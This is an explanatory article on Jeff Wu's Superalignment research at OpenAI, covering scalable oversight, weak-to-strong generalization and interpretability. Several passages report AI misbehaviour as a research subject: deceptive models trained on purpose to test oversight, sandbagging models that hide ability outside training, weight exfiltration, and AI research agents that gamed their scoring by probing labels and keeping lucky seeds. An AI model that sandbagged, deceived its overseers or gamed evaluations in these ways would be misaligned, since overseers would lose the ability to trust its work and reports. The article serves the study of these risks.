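# Jeff Wu's work on OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023–2024

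## Wu's earlier work and the plan of July 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set up a research team to solve the problem of aligning AI systems much smarter than humans. It called both the problem and the team Superalignment. Aligning an AI system means making it do what the people responsible for it intend. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team, which lasted until May 2024. Jeffrey (Jeff) Wu, one of the team's researchers, was a primary author of its best-known paper and managed the core researchers on a project to make sense of the internal activity of language models.

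Wu earned degrees in mathematics and computer science at MIT, helped build Terminal.com, a cloud-computing start-up that Udacity later bought, and spent two years as an engineer at Google Research before joining OpenAI in August 2018. According to his CV, he trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and the early iterations of GPT-3, work that took the company's largest models from 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to over 6 billion. He then worked on models that learn from people, first to write better summaries than humans did and then to summarize books, followed by the first beta version of the "instruct" models, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions. He says he is broadly interested in AI systems that are "honest and kind to humans".

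### Human feedback and its limit

GPT-2 and GPT-3 were pretrained (base) models: OpenAI had trained them only to predict text. Such a model continues a question as readily as it answers one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the usual way to make an assistant out of it. Researchers start by finetuning the model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task, here good answers that people have written. Next, people look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From a large number of these choices the researchers train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r, such that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

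log [ P(people pick A) / P(people pick B) ] = r(A) − r(B)

The predicted chance that people pick A is 50% when the two answers have equal scores and about 73% when A scores 1 point higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers with high scores, while a penalty keeps it from moving too far from the original model.

This method depends on the judgment of the person who chooses between the model's answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the Superalignment paper on which Wu was a primary author, describes a hypothetical model that produces a million lines of very complicated code. A human evaluator could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. The reward model would still learn from the evaluator's choices, but those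 choices would no longer track these qualities.

In a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leike said that RLHF penalizes the mistakes that people find. A model trained this way could learn to avoid mistakes in general or only those that people would find, and the training data fit both outcomes equally well. He added that training rewards a falsehood when the evaluator believes it, and doesn't reliably reward the model for stating a correct fact about biology that the evaluator has never heard of.

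### Scalable oversight

The obvious remedy is to give human evaluators AI help so they can judge work that is too hard to check alone. Researchers call this scalable oversight. Wu had worked on it for years before the Superalignment team existed, and two of his papers show its main variants.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) worked on a task that is difficult because of its length, since judging a summary of a novel normally requires having read the novel. They cut each book into chunks and trained a GPT-3 model to summarize each chunk, then to summarize the joined summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, labelers compared summaries only with the short text they summarized, so nobody had to read the book to supervise the training. In a test on 40 popular new books, a little over 5% of the best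 model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, a score that human-written summaries sometimes received. The model's average remained well below the human average. Some of the errors came from splitting up the books. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand for a dance, but the model saw only that chunk and wrote a summary about marriage. Wu and Long Ouyang contributed equally to the paper, and Leike and Paul Christiano managed the team.

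Splitting up a task does not help much when nobody notices a flaw. To help people notice such flaws, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), with Wu as one of three equal first authors, trained models to write critiques of summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They assumed that checking a flaw someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. Labelers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers without them. The researchers also compared how well the same model could tell flawed answers from sound ones with how well it could describe the flaws. They found no clear trend of the second ability catching up with the first as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express in their critiques. Leike later described the gap between the two abilities as something to watch closely, because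 a wide gap would mean that the assistant leaves out problems the evaluator needs to hear about.

The Superalignment team continued this line of work in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), whose six authors do not include Wu. They describe the paper as the joint work of the team's scalable oversight group. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the model caught more bugs than contractors whom OpenAI paid for code review. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each example, though the researchers granted that better reviewers surely exist. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about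 as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

### The announcement

AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) lists three pillars of OpenAI's alignment research before the summer of 2023: training AI with human feedback, training AI to assist human evaluation, and training AI to do alignment research. Wu's papers belong to the first two, while the plan of July 2023 centred on the third.

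The plan appeared on 5 July in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The company gave itself four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, and set itself the demanding test of producing evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, to be spent over those four years. Leike told Wiblin that the total included everything OpenAI then had access to and everything it had placed purchase orders for, and that the pledged compute was for the problem and not only for his team. Because the pledge was based on what OpenAI had secured by 2023, it would be much less than a fifth of what the company held in 2027. How much of the compute the team received became an issue when the team broke up.

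The intermediate goal was a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that could do the team's work. OpenAI would run it on vast amounts of compute and have it work on aligning its successors. In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said he expected the system to take over one kind of task after another, rather than replace employees one at a time, until it did 99% or 99.9% of the tasks and the remaining humans got a hundred or a thousand times as much research done. Some of those tasks are ordinary engineering, such as running experiments. He thought the others, such as deciding which experiment would improve scalable oversight, were harder to automate and more valuable. He had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found that it was not smart enough to be of much use.

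Leike told Wiblin that the team's job was to work out how to make an automated machine learning researcher trustworthy once it existed. Many readers thought OpenAI was building a brilliant one, but Leike said others would build such a system in any case. His rough timetable was to have the alignment techniques after two years and the automated researcher mostly done after three, leaving a year for superintelligence itself.

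OpenAI divided the work of aligning this first researcher into three steps. The first was to develop a training signal for tasks that people find hard to evaluate. Scalable oversight contributed to this step by improving the evaluation, and research on generalization contributed by studying how a model trained on tasks that people can supervise will behave on tasks that they cannot. Wu's main contribution to the team was part of the generalization research: the December 2023 experiments in which a weak model supervises a strong one.

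The next step was validation, which meant checking whether the training had worked. OpenAI included in it robustness research, which automated the search for problematic behaviour, and automated interpretability, which used AI to find problematic structure inside a model. The neuron explanations of May 2023 were part of validation, as was the later work on sparse autoencoders, for which Wu managed the core researchers. Leike insisted on keeping validation separate from training, because a model trained to pass an interpretability test may learn only to pass the test. He was also more worried about measuring alignment than about improving it, since he doubted that anyone would want to deploy a system they knew to be misaligned. He feared a case where experts disagreed, the evidence was inconclusive, and every week of delay cost the company a great deal of money.

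The last step was to stress-test the whole pipeline through adversarial testing. Researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their methods caught them. Leike told Filan this was like hiring someone to break into a building and shake the owner's hand. The model's secret goal would be harmless, such as running a Python command that does nothing, so researchers could measure how well the model evaded detection without creating the danger they wanted to detect.

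### What the plan took for granted

Five months later the plan turned up again in an appendix to the weak-to-strong paper. Burns and colleagues adopted it with one notable change of tone. OpenAI had spoken of a "roughly human-level" researcher, whereas the paper expects the first model able to automate alignment research to be qualitatively superhuman in important respects, which is why RLHF was unlikely to be enough for it. The appendix then gives six assumptions behind an alignment plan based on weak-to-strong generalization, the hope that a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels will outperform that supervisor:

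1. Pretrained base models are not deceptive. They will be highly intelligent but will not have long-term goals of their own, so researchers can draw abilities out of them safely.
2. The concepts that researchers draw out, such as "this code is safe", either stand up to heavy optimization or do not have to. A reward model that works on ordinary answers can fail once training searches hard for answers that score well.
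3. The concepts that people care about are natural ones for a future AI system. Somewhere in the model there is something close enough to honesty, extended to hard cases in a way that people would endorse if they understood what the model does.
4. Takeoff is gradual. Somewhat superhuman models will be around for long enough to finish the work before superintelligence arrives.
5. Moderately superhuman models are enough. The gap between supervisor and model might be, say, at most four orders of magnitude of effective compute, a factor of 10,000.
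6. Nobody needs to solve the philosophy of human values first. It is enough to align a superhuman researcher well enough to avoid egregious catastrophe.

Wu and his co-authors wrote that they did not think these assumptions were necessarily valid by default. They wanted researchers to test them, work to make them true, or limit the damage if they turned out to be false. They also called the list incomplete and warned that alignment plans that look different often rely on the same assumptions, so several plans can fail together.

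Leike, also an author of the paper, had told Filan in the summer that he thought a fast takeoff reasonably likely, which is in tension with the paper's assumption of a gradual one. The two views can be reconciled, but only by relying more on the automated researcher. Leike's answer to a fast takeoff was to have AI systems do the equivalent of thousands of years of alignment work every week. For that to help, the systems must be available and trustworthy before the fast part begins.

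### Is the researcher itself the danger?

The main objection to the plan concerns this point. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, praised OpenAI's resources and candour but rejected the core idea. He argued that alignment research is not a narrow skill, so a human-level alignment researcher would be a general intelligence, able to build stronger AI as well as align it. In his view, the plan therefore needs a solution to much of the alignment problem at stage one, before the machine that was supposed to help with it can be trusted. He also doubted the later stages, in which system A aligns B and B aligns C, because he expected flaws to carry over and accumulate as in a game of telephone.

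Leike answered this and related objections in two interviews, in which Wu took no part. Filan suggested that a useful alignment researcher must be creative, plan towards goals and be very good at thinking about misalignment, which together sounds like a description of a dangerous system. Leike said the question was empirical. Nobody knows in which order abilities will appear as models grow, he said, but researchers can measure the dangerous ones, such as coherent deception or a model's ability to copy its own weights out of the lab, and compare them with how much the model helps. He thought long-term goals were unnecessary, because a model could do small, self-contained jobs (read this paper, suggest the next experiment) that people could string together. Working this way would waste some of the model's ability, but OpenAI could accept that because an internal research tool does not have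 to compete in a market.

Filan pointed out that choosing the next experiment well requires some grasp of what the whole programme is for. Leike agreed that the model's instructions would have to include the broader goals, but said that training would still reward each step by itself, without waiting years to see how the research turned out. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because it depends on how developers choose to train their systems, and developers who want more capable agents have a reason to choose otherwise.

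Leike responded to the objection that such a system would speed up AI development just as much. Far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, he argued, so if automation helps both groups equally, the smaller one gains more. Large training runs also take months, and the alignment team could use the current system in the meantime. Wiblin asked what would happen if a model could escape and do great damage before it was any good at alignment. Leike was fairly optimistic that the useful abilities would come first, but he offered no proof and said that this was why people had to measure.

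The other half of the objection is that nobody could check the machine's work. Leike conceded to Wiblin that a person reading an alignment paper by an AI system might miss its flaws, and that human scientists have got away with fake research for decades. But he argued that evaluating is generally easier than producing. For example, it is easier to choose a good smartphone than to build one, and easier to recognize a good research idea than to have it. People would also only have to judge whether a proposal would align the next model, which he called GPT-N+1, rather than judge a finished theory of superintelligence. They would have better tools at each round and would look at all the results.

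Mowshowitz thought that evaluation may well be easier for most tasks, but that the tasks where it is hard are the ones where an AI system could deceive its overseers, so he was not reassured by its being easier on average. Christiano, who had helped to manage the book-summary team, agreed with many of Leike's claims and described a dilemma in them. If people approve an AI system's actions by judging its proposals in advance, they will reject good ideas that they cannot follow, and the system will fall behind less careful rivals. If they judge by results, they give the system a reason to seize control of whatever measures the results. He did not expect either problem to cause trouble soon, and thought it plausible that AI could do a great deal of research before takeover became a serious risk.

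Filan worried that training critique models like those in the papers above might produce critiques that merely sound right. An evaluator using such a model would then get better at spotting things that only seem to be problems. Leike called this an important and valid concern. He proposed to test for it by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing whether scalable oversight caught it.

Since 2023, the argument has moved mostly towards the problem of checking automated alignment research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that even honest AI systems, which don't sabotage research on purpose, could lead people to deploy a dangerous successor. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred reassuring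 studies may provide far less evidence than a hundred independent ones. Leike's step-by-step bootstrapping has the same problem, because each step relies on a judgement that the next model is safe, and people are bad at checking such judgements.

Automated alignment research now exists for problems where results are easy to score. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), researchers built agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and set each to reduce a single known failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reliably improved scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The researchers chose these failures because they could test a remedy against a benchmark fixed in advance instead of relying on a person's opinion. They list scalable oversight among the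 alignment tasks that are still hard to supervise.

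## Training strong models on weak models' labels, December 2023

The Superalignment team's generalization group studied whether a capable model trained on labels full of mistakes learns the mistakes or the intended task. Scalable oversight tries to improve the supervisor's judgment, whereas this group worked on the case where it stays poor. Burns and colleagues published the group's experiments in December 2023. Wu is one of the paper's ten primary authors, and Leike and Sutskever are the other two authors. Burns and colleagues describe the work as a joint project of the group and don't list individual contributions, so there is no public record of which experiments were Wu's.

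### A small model in place of the human

In 2023 nobody could study people supervising a model much smarter than themselves, because no such model existed. The researchers replaced the human with a small language model and used it to supervise a large one. They called the small model the weak supervisor and the large one the strong student.

Wu and his coauthors had a reason to expect the strong model to generalize beyond the weak model's labels rather than just imitate them. A pretrained model that can write complicated code probably already represents whether the code does what the user asked. Bad labels would be a hopeless way to teach the model a new skill, but here they only have to indicate which of its existing abilities to use.

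Each experiment consists of three training runs:

1. Finetune the small model on correct labels, then have it label examples that it has not seen. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Finetune the large model on those labels, errors included. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Finetune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, the best that one could hope for from the second run.

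The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

In an invented example, the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, so the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. The PGR is 0 when the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 when the errors in the labels did no harm. Because the measure is relative, a student can recover half the gap and still get 30% of the questions wrong, as in this example.

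All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. The paper's "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself.

### Results of plain finetuning

The students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by how much depended heavily on the task.

The best results came from 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which the researchers turned into yes-or-no questions. Even with very weak supervisors, the students recovered more than 20% of the gap. This share rose with the size of both models and was often above 50% for the largest students.

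The chess task was to find the best first move in puzzles from the website Lichess. PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. With a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, which is a problem for a method meant for superhuman models. Some large students solved fewer puzzles after training on very weak labels than they had without any finetuning.

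The third task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, using the data OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's reward models on. The students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. This task is the closest to actual alignment work, since RLHF depends on a reward model. The researchers took the result as evidence that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

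### Three remedies

Each of the three tasks had a remedy that worked best on it. For the language datasets it was an extra term in the training loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answers even where they contradict the supervisor:

L(f) = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability of "yes" on example x, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. f̂_t(x) is the student's own answer, rounded to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the supervisor's labels dominate at the start.

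The formula is equivalent to training on a blend of the two answers. In another hypothetical case, α is 0.75, the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, and the student's answer rounds to 1. The blended target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training moves the student towards a fairly confident "yes", although the supervisor gave "no" the higher probability.

This raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it did slightly worse than plain finetuning for smaller students. The researchers set t so that exactly half the examples in each batch rounded to yes, which suited their datasets because they had balanced them. They noted that this step is practical only when there are few possible answers.

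In chess, where small gaps between supervisor and student caused little trouble, replacing one large step with several small ones helped. The weakest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for the next. With two intermediate sizes between the supervisor and the final student, accuracy kept rising with the size of the student instead of flattening out. This method is a small version of the bootstrapping in the July plan. It brought only small gains on the language datasets and none in reward modeling.

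For reward modeling, the researchers added a stage before training the student on weak labels. To make the relevant concepts more prominent inside the model, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations and candidate answers, without showing it which answers people had preferred. This generative finetuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. Some of the gain may have come from the answers themselves, because people or stronger models had written some of them.

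None of the remedies worked everywhere. Burns and colleagues presented them as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them on deployed systems.

### Why the student does not simply copy

With unlimited data, a student trained only to match its supervisor would copy it perfectly, and PGR would be zero. The students in these experiments were starting to do this. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the data once, as it began to pick up the supervisor's errors. On the language datasets, stopping at peak accuracy instead of training to the end would have raised PGR by 15 points, but finding the peak requires the correct labels. Larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less than smaller ones did, which surprised the researchers because larger models have more capacity to fit those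 errors.

The kind of error mattered as much as the number of errors. In a simplified experiment on science questions, the researchers trained small classifiers on the internal activity of a language model. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly, the student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers instead added the same number of errors at random, the student was much more accurate than its labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn.

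The analogy is weakest here because people make systematic mistakes, and future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, having trained on so much of it. The paper calls this problem imitation saliency. To test an extreme version, the researchers put the weak model's label in the prompt and then asked the student for its own answer, so that copying took no effort. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046 ± 0.108, although several tasks still showed some improvement. The test is harsher than reality, because a real superhuman model would have to work out what its supervisor would say rather than read it in the prompt. Still, it shows that the good results depended on the students being bad at imitating their supervisors, something future models may do well.

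The other weakness is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's pretraining data contained much human-level work, very likely including questions similar to those in the tests. Superhuman knowledge will not be available on the internet in the same way, and may be harder to draw out. The researchers had one reassuring result, from image recognition. They used AlexNet, a network from 2012, to label photographs for a much stronger vision model pretrained without category labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. It is therefore possible to draw out knowledge that was not explicit in a model's pretraining data, at least for recognizing objects.

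### Theory since 2023

Later theory has made the difference between copyable and uncopyable errors precise. The clearest statement comes from Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, for a student that fits the closest linear model to its labels and an error measured by its square. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student is able to represent, which it inherits, and a part that it cannot represent, which it filters out:

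supervisor's error = inherited + filtered
student's error = inherited + A

A is the error the student would make even with correct labels. The student therefore outperforms its supervisor exactly when the filtered part is larger than A. If A is zero, the improvement equals the squared disagreement between student and supervisor, as Charikar and colleagues established in 2024. Two equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students, depending on where the supervisors' errors lie.

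This is a problem for anyone who has to choose a supervisor without knowing the correct answers. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs, supervisors and students, which differ only in the unknown correct answers. Training on a certain supervisor's labels raises the error by 1 in the first situation and lowers it by 3 in the second. No amount of unlabelled data is enough to distinguish the two situations, but a limited number of correct labels is, and Li and Cai calculate how many are needed.

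The amount of weak supervision matters too. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a teacher and a student with the same kind of linear model and training rule. The student can still outperform the teacher, but in some conditions only when the number of labels is in an intermediate range. With too few labels it learns too little of the task, and with too many it fits the teacher's noise. The practical advice is similar to that of *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), whose error bounds suggest using an accurate supervisor with well-calibrated confidence and not training the student for too long.

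These linear models leave out pretraining, on which the original argument rested. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested its role using 154 saved copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open language models, taken at different points in pretraining. They trained each copy on preference labels from a model of about a billion parameters. For roughly the first 15 copies of Pythia, the student failed to beat its supervisor. Its accuracy then rose with further pretraining before levelling off. A simple linear classifier's accuracy at reading the right answer from the model's internal activity predicted the outcome better than the usual measure of pretraining progress did. This supports the idea that weak labels draw out something already present in the student. However, the experiment covered only judgments of helpfulness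 and harmlessness, and the linear results show that in some mathematical settings a student can beat its supervisor without pretraining.

### Unfamiliar data and uncooperative models

In most of the 2023 experiments, the supervisor labelled the kind of data it had trained on, but people supervising a superhuman model would often be judging work unlike anything they had seen. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained supervisors on ordinary photographs and had them label corrupted ones. On 11 of the 19 types of corruption, the student did worse than its supervisor, so the PGR was negative. Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak models. The student first trains on examples where they all agree, then learns the task and how much weight to give each weak model at the same time. RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor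 without being told which one it was, and beat the best alternative method by 55% in image classification and 33% in preference alignment. However, it needs at least one decent supervisor and can do little about a mistake that all the supervisors share.

If the knowledge is already in the model, a supervisor may not be necessary. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels the model finds mutually predictable, then finetunes the model on them. On school mathematics problems and a test of truthfulness, this matched training on correct labels. But mutually predictable labels can track something other than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a range of methods that use no labels, or only labels for easy examples, on data with more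 distracting features. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that tracked political leaning more closely than fact. In mathematics problems, adding a character who agreed with one of the solutions cut the accuracy of most methods by over 10 percentage points.

They did not test any weak-to-strong methods, but pointed out that such methods use confidence losses similar to those in their study. The same worry applies to the 2023 remedy, because the confidence loss strengthens the student's first answers whether they track the truth or a distracting feature. Weak labels may prevent this if they favour truth over the distracting feature, but this has not yet been tested.

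All of this assumes that the student is not working against its supervisors, which is also the first assumption in the paper's alignment plan. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026), by Emil Ryd, a fellow of the research programme MATS, and others, does not make this assumption. The researchers trained models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, then used weak supervision to try to recover their full ability on mathematics, science and programming problems. Finetuning on the weak supervisor's examples was not enough when the supervisor was much weaker than the model. Reinforcement learning alone nearly always led the model to exploit flaws in the scoring. Combining the two reliably brought out the hidden ability if the model could not tell training from deployment. A model that could tell them apart could perform well in training and go back to sandbagging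 afterwards.

That condition is hard to guarantee for a model smarter than its supervisors. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* adds that the tasks were short and had a single step, and that the sandbagging came from narrow finetuning, so it may be shallower than deception a model develops by itself.

### AI agents take up the problem

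In 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues used weak-to-strong training to test the Superalignment team's larger goal, an automated alignment researcher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they gave the problem to nine agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, two of the paper's five authors, had also worked on the 2023 paper. The task suits automation because each idea can be scored by its PGR. The agents had to train a 4-billion-parameter student on labels from a half-billion-parameter model, and the data were again human preferences between chat answers.

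Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, or 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. Each agent started from a different line of research, ran its own experiments, and shared findings and code with the others. When they weren't assigned one, the agents soon converged on a few popular ideas and made slower progress. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, looks for a direction in the student's internal activity that separates good answers from bad, without using any labels. It then favours training examples where this direction agrees with the weak label, and adjusts the student until its preference no longer depends on which answer comes first.

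The agents also cheated in ways that none of the authors had predicted. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some worked out correct labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. Another approach was to train with many random seeds, keep the luckiest model and use it to train the next generation. On a programming dataset, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which bypassed both the weak teacher and the student. The authors acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which researchers use to tune a method, so the 0.97 probably overstates how well the best method works.

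A more basic difficulty is that computing PGR requires correct labels, which are missing for the problems superalignment is meant to address. Wen and colleagues hope that agents can find a general method on problems with an answer key, and that people can then apply it to problems without one. How well the methods transfer is therefore at least as important as the record score. The best method worked on new mathematics and programming datasets with only its settings adjusted. Another worked in mathematics but failed in programming, where the student's answers before training, which it relied on, were much poorer. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not found a good way to elicit the base model's preferences, since they had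 only asked it to choose between A and B in a single token.

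## Looking inside language models, May 2023 to June 2024

On 9 May 2023, Wu and his colleagues published a method for using one language model to describe the neurons in another. He was therefore already helping to lead an attempt to check models from the inside when OpenAI made automated interpretability part of its plan that July. By May 2024, the group had given up on describing neurons and was training sparse autoencoders on GPT-4.

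### Explaining neurons with GPT-4

A neuron in a language model produces a number, its activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads. To learn what a neuron responds to, researchers used to read through the passages that activated it most. That is slow work for one neuron, and the largest version of GPT-2 has 307,200 of them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the job to GPT-4, in a loop of three steps:

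1. Explain. GPT-4 reads passages that activate the neuron strongly, along with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives the example "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".
2. Simulate. GPT-4 gets the explanation and some text without the activations, and predicts the activation at each token.
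3. Score. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones, so an explanation that predicts the neuron perfectly gets 1.

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. A later count by other researchers put the number at 1,700, or 0.6%. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than those people wrote. Scores rose slowly with better explainer models. But Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out in *Automated Interpretability* that scores fell sharply as the model under study grew, which was a problem because OpenAI eventually wanted to use the method on its largest models.

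According to the paper's contribution statement, Wu and William Saunders led and managed the project. Wu and Leo Gao built the core infrastructure, and Wu ran the experiments on how the amount of training GPT-2 had received affected the scores. He also built the infrastructure for ablation scoring and ran its first experiments, which Dan Mossing then completed. Ablation means switching off one internal part of a model to see what changes in its output. Here the researchers overwrote the neuron's activations instead of removing them:

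ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is how much GPT-2's predictions change when the simulated activations replace the real ones. D(average) is how much they change when the neuron's average activation is used instead. A score of 1 means that GPT-2's predictions stay the same with the simulated neuron, and 0 means that the simulation does no better than the average. This is a better test than correlation because it measures the neuron's effect on the model's predictions, but it takes a lot of compute. The researchers mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

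Wu's other experiments changed the model's activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its activation, instead of changing the explanation. Gabriel Goh suggested a sparse activation function, and Wu implemented and analysed the experiments. Models with different activation functions got better explanation scores.

### Where the explanations fail

Gao found a neuron that activates on "stop" when the word follows "don't" or "can't". An explanation that wrongly predicts activation on every "stop" still gets a high score, because the test passages that strongly activate the neuron all contain the word and the random ones rarely do.

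Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured how common such mistakes are. They took 300 of the neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and wrote sentences to test each explanation. The neurons activated on 64% of the strings that their explanations covered (precision), and the explanations covered 50% of the strings that activated the neurons (recall). F1, which combines the two measures, was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with neurons at random. The explanations therefore contain real information, but the sample came from the highest-scoring 0.6%. Within that group, the correlation between F1 and GPT-4's score was −0.1, so a score of 0.95 gave no more reason to trust an explanation than a score of 0.8.

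They also ran a causal test. GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. Suppose a neuron's explanation is "years". The researchers run the model on this sentence but replace the neuron's activation with the one it has when the sentence mentions 2000 instead. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001.

On most tasks, the neurons that GPT-4's explanations picked out had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Numbers were the exception, but even there the explanations did much worse than simply choosing the neurons whose activations best tracked the relevant tokens. Even a correct explanation could fail if a model spreads a concept over many neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron changed the answer. But the simpler method faced the same difficulty and did far better with the same number of neurons.

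Part of the problem is that English can be ambiguous. More than 30% of the explanations contain the words "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta.

### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

OpenAI had acknowledged that a neuron may represent many distinct concepts and so have no short explanation. In the 2023 paper, Gao tested a possible way around this by looking for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, that were easy to explain. He started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated. In the layer he tested, these directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. The network therefore contained things GPT-4 could explain that did not correspond to single neurons.

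The usual explanation for this is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept has its own direction and the directions overlap. This works because only a few concepts are relevant to any one token. If the hypothesis is right, researchers should be able to recover the directions by looking for a large set from which a few at a time can rebuild the model's activity. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns such a set without labels. Ideally, each of its units, called latents, stands for one recognizable concept. The large-scale comparison in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) later confirmed that latents are much easier to interpret than neurons.

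By early 2024 several groups had trained sparse autoencoders, mostly small ones on small models. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) set out to find a training method that would work on GPT-4. The paper came out in June 2024, when the Superalignment team no longer existed, but it credits the work to the team's interpretability group.

The input x is the activity at one token in the model's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. The encoder turns x into latent activations z, and the decoder turns these into a reconstruction x̂:

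z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))
x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre
loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The autoencoder learns the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offset b_pre. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Goh suggested TopK, as he had suggested the sparse activation function a year earlier.

In a made-up example, the activity is two numbers, x = (3, 5), with b_pre at zero and k = 1. There are four latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the four values before TopK are 3, 5, 5.8 and −0.6. TopK leaves (0, 0, 5.8, 0). The reconstruction is 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 4.64), and the loss is 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.36. Training changes the directions to make this loss small on average over billions of tokens.

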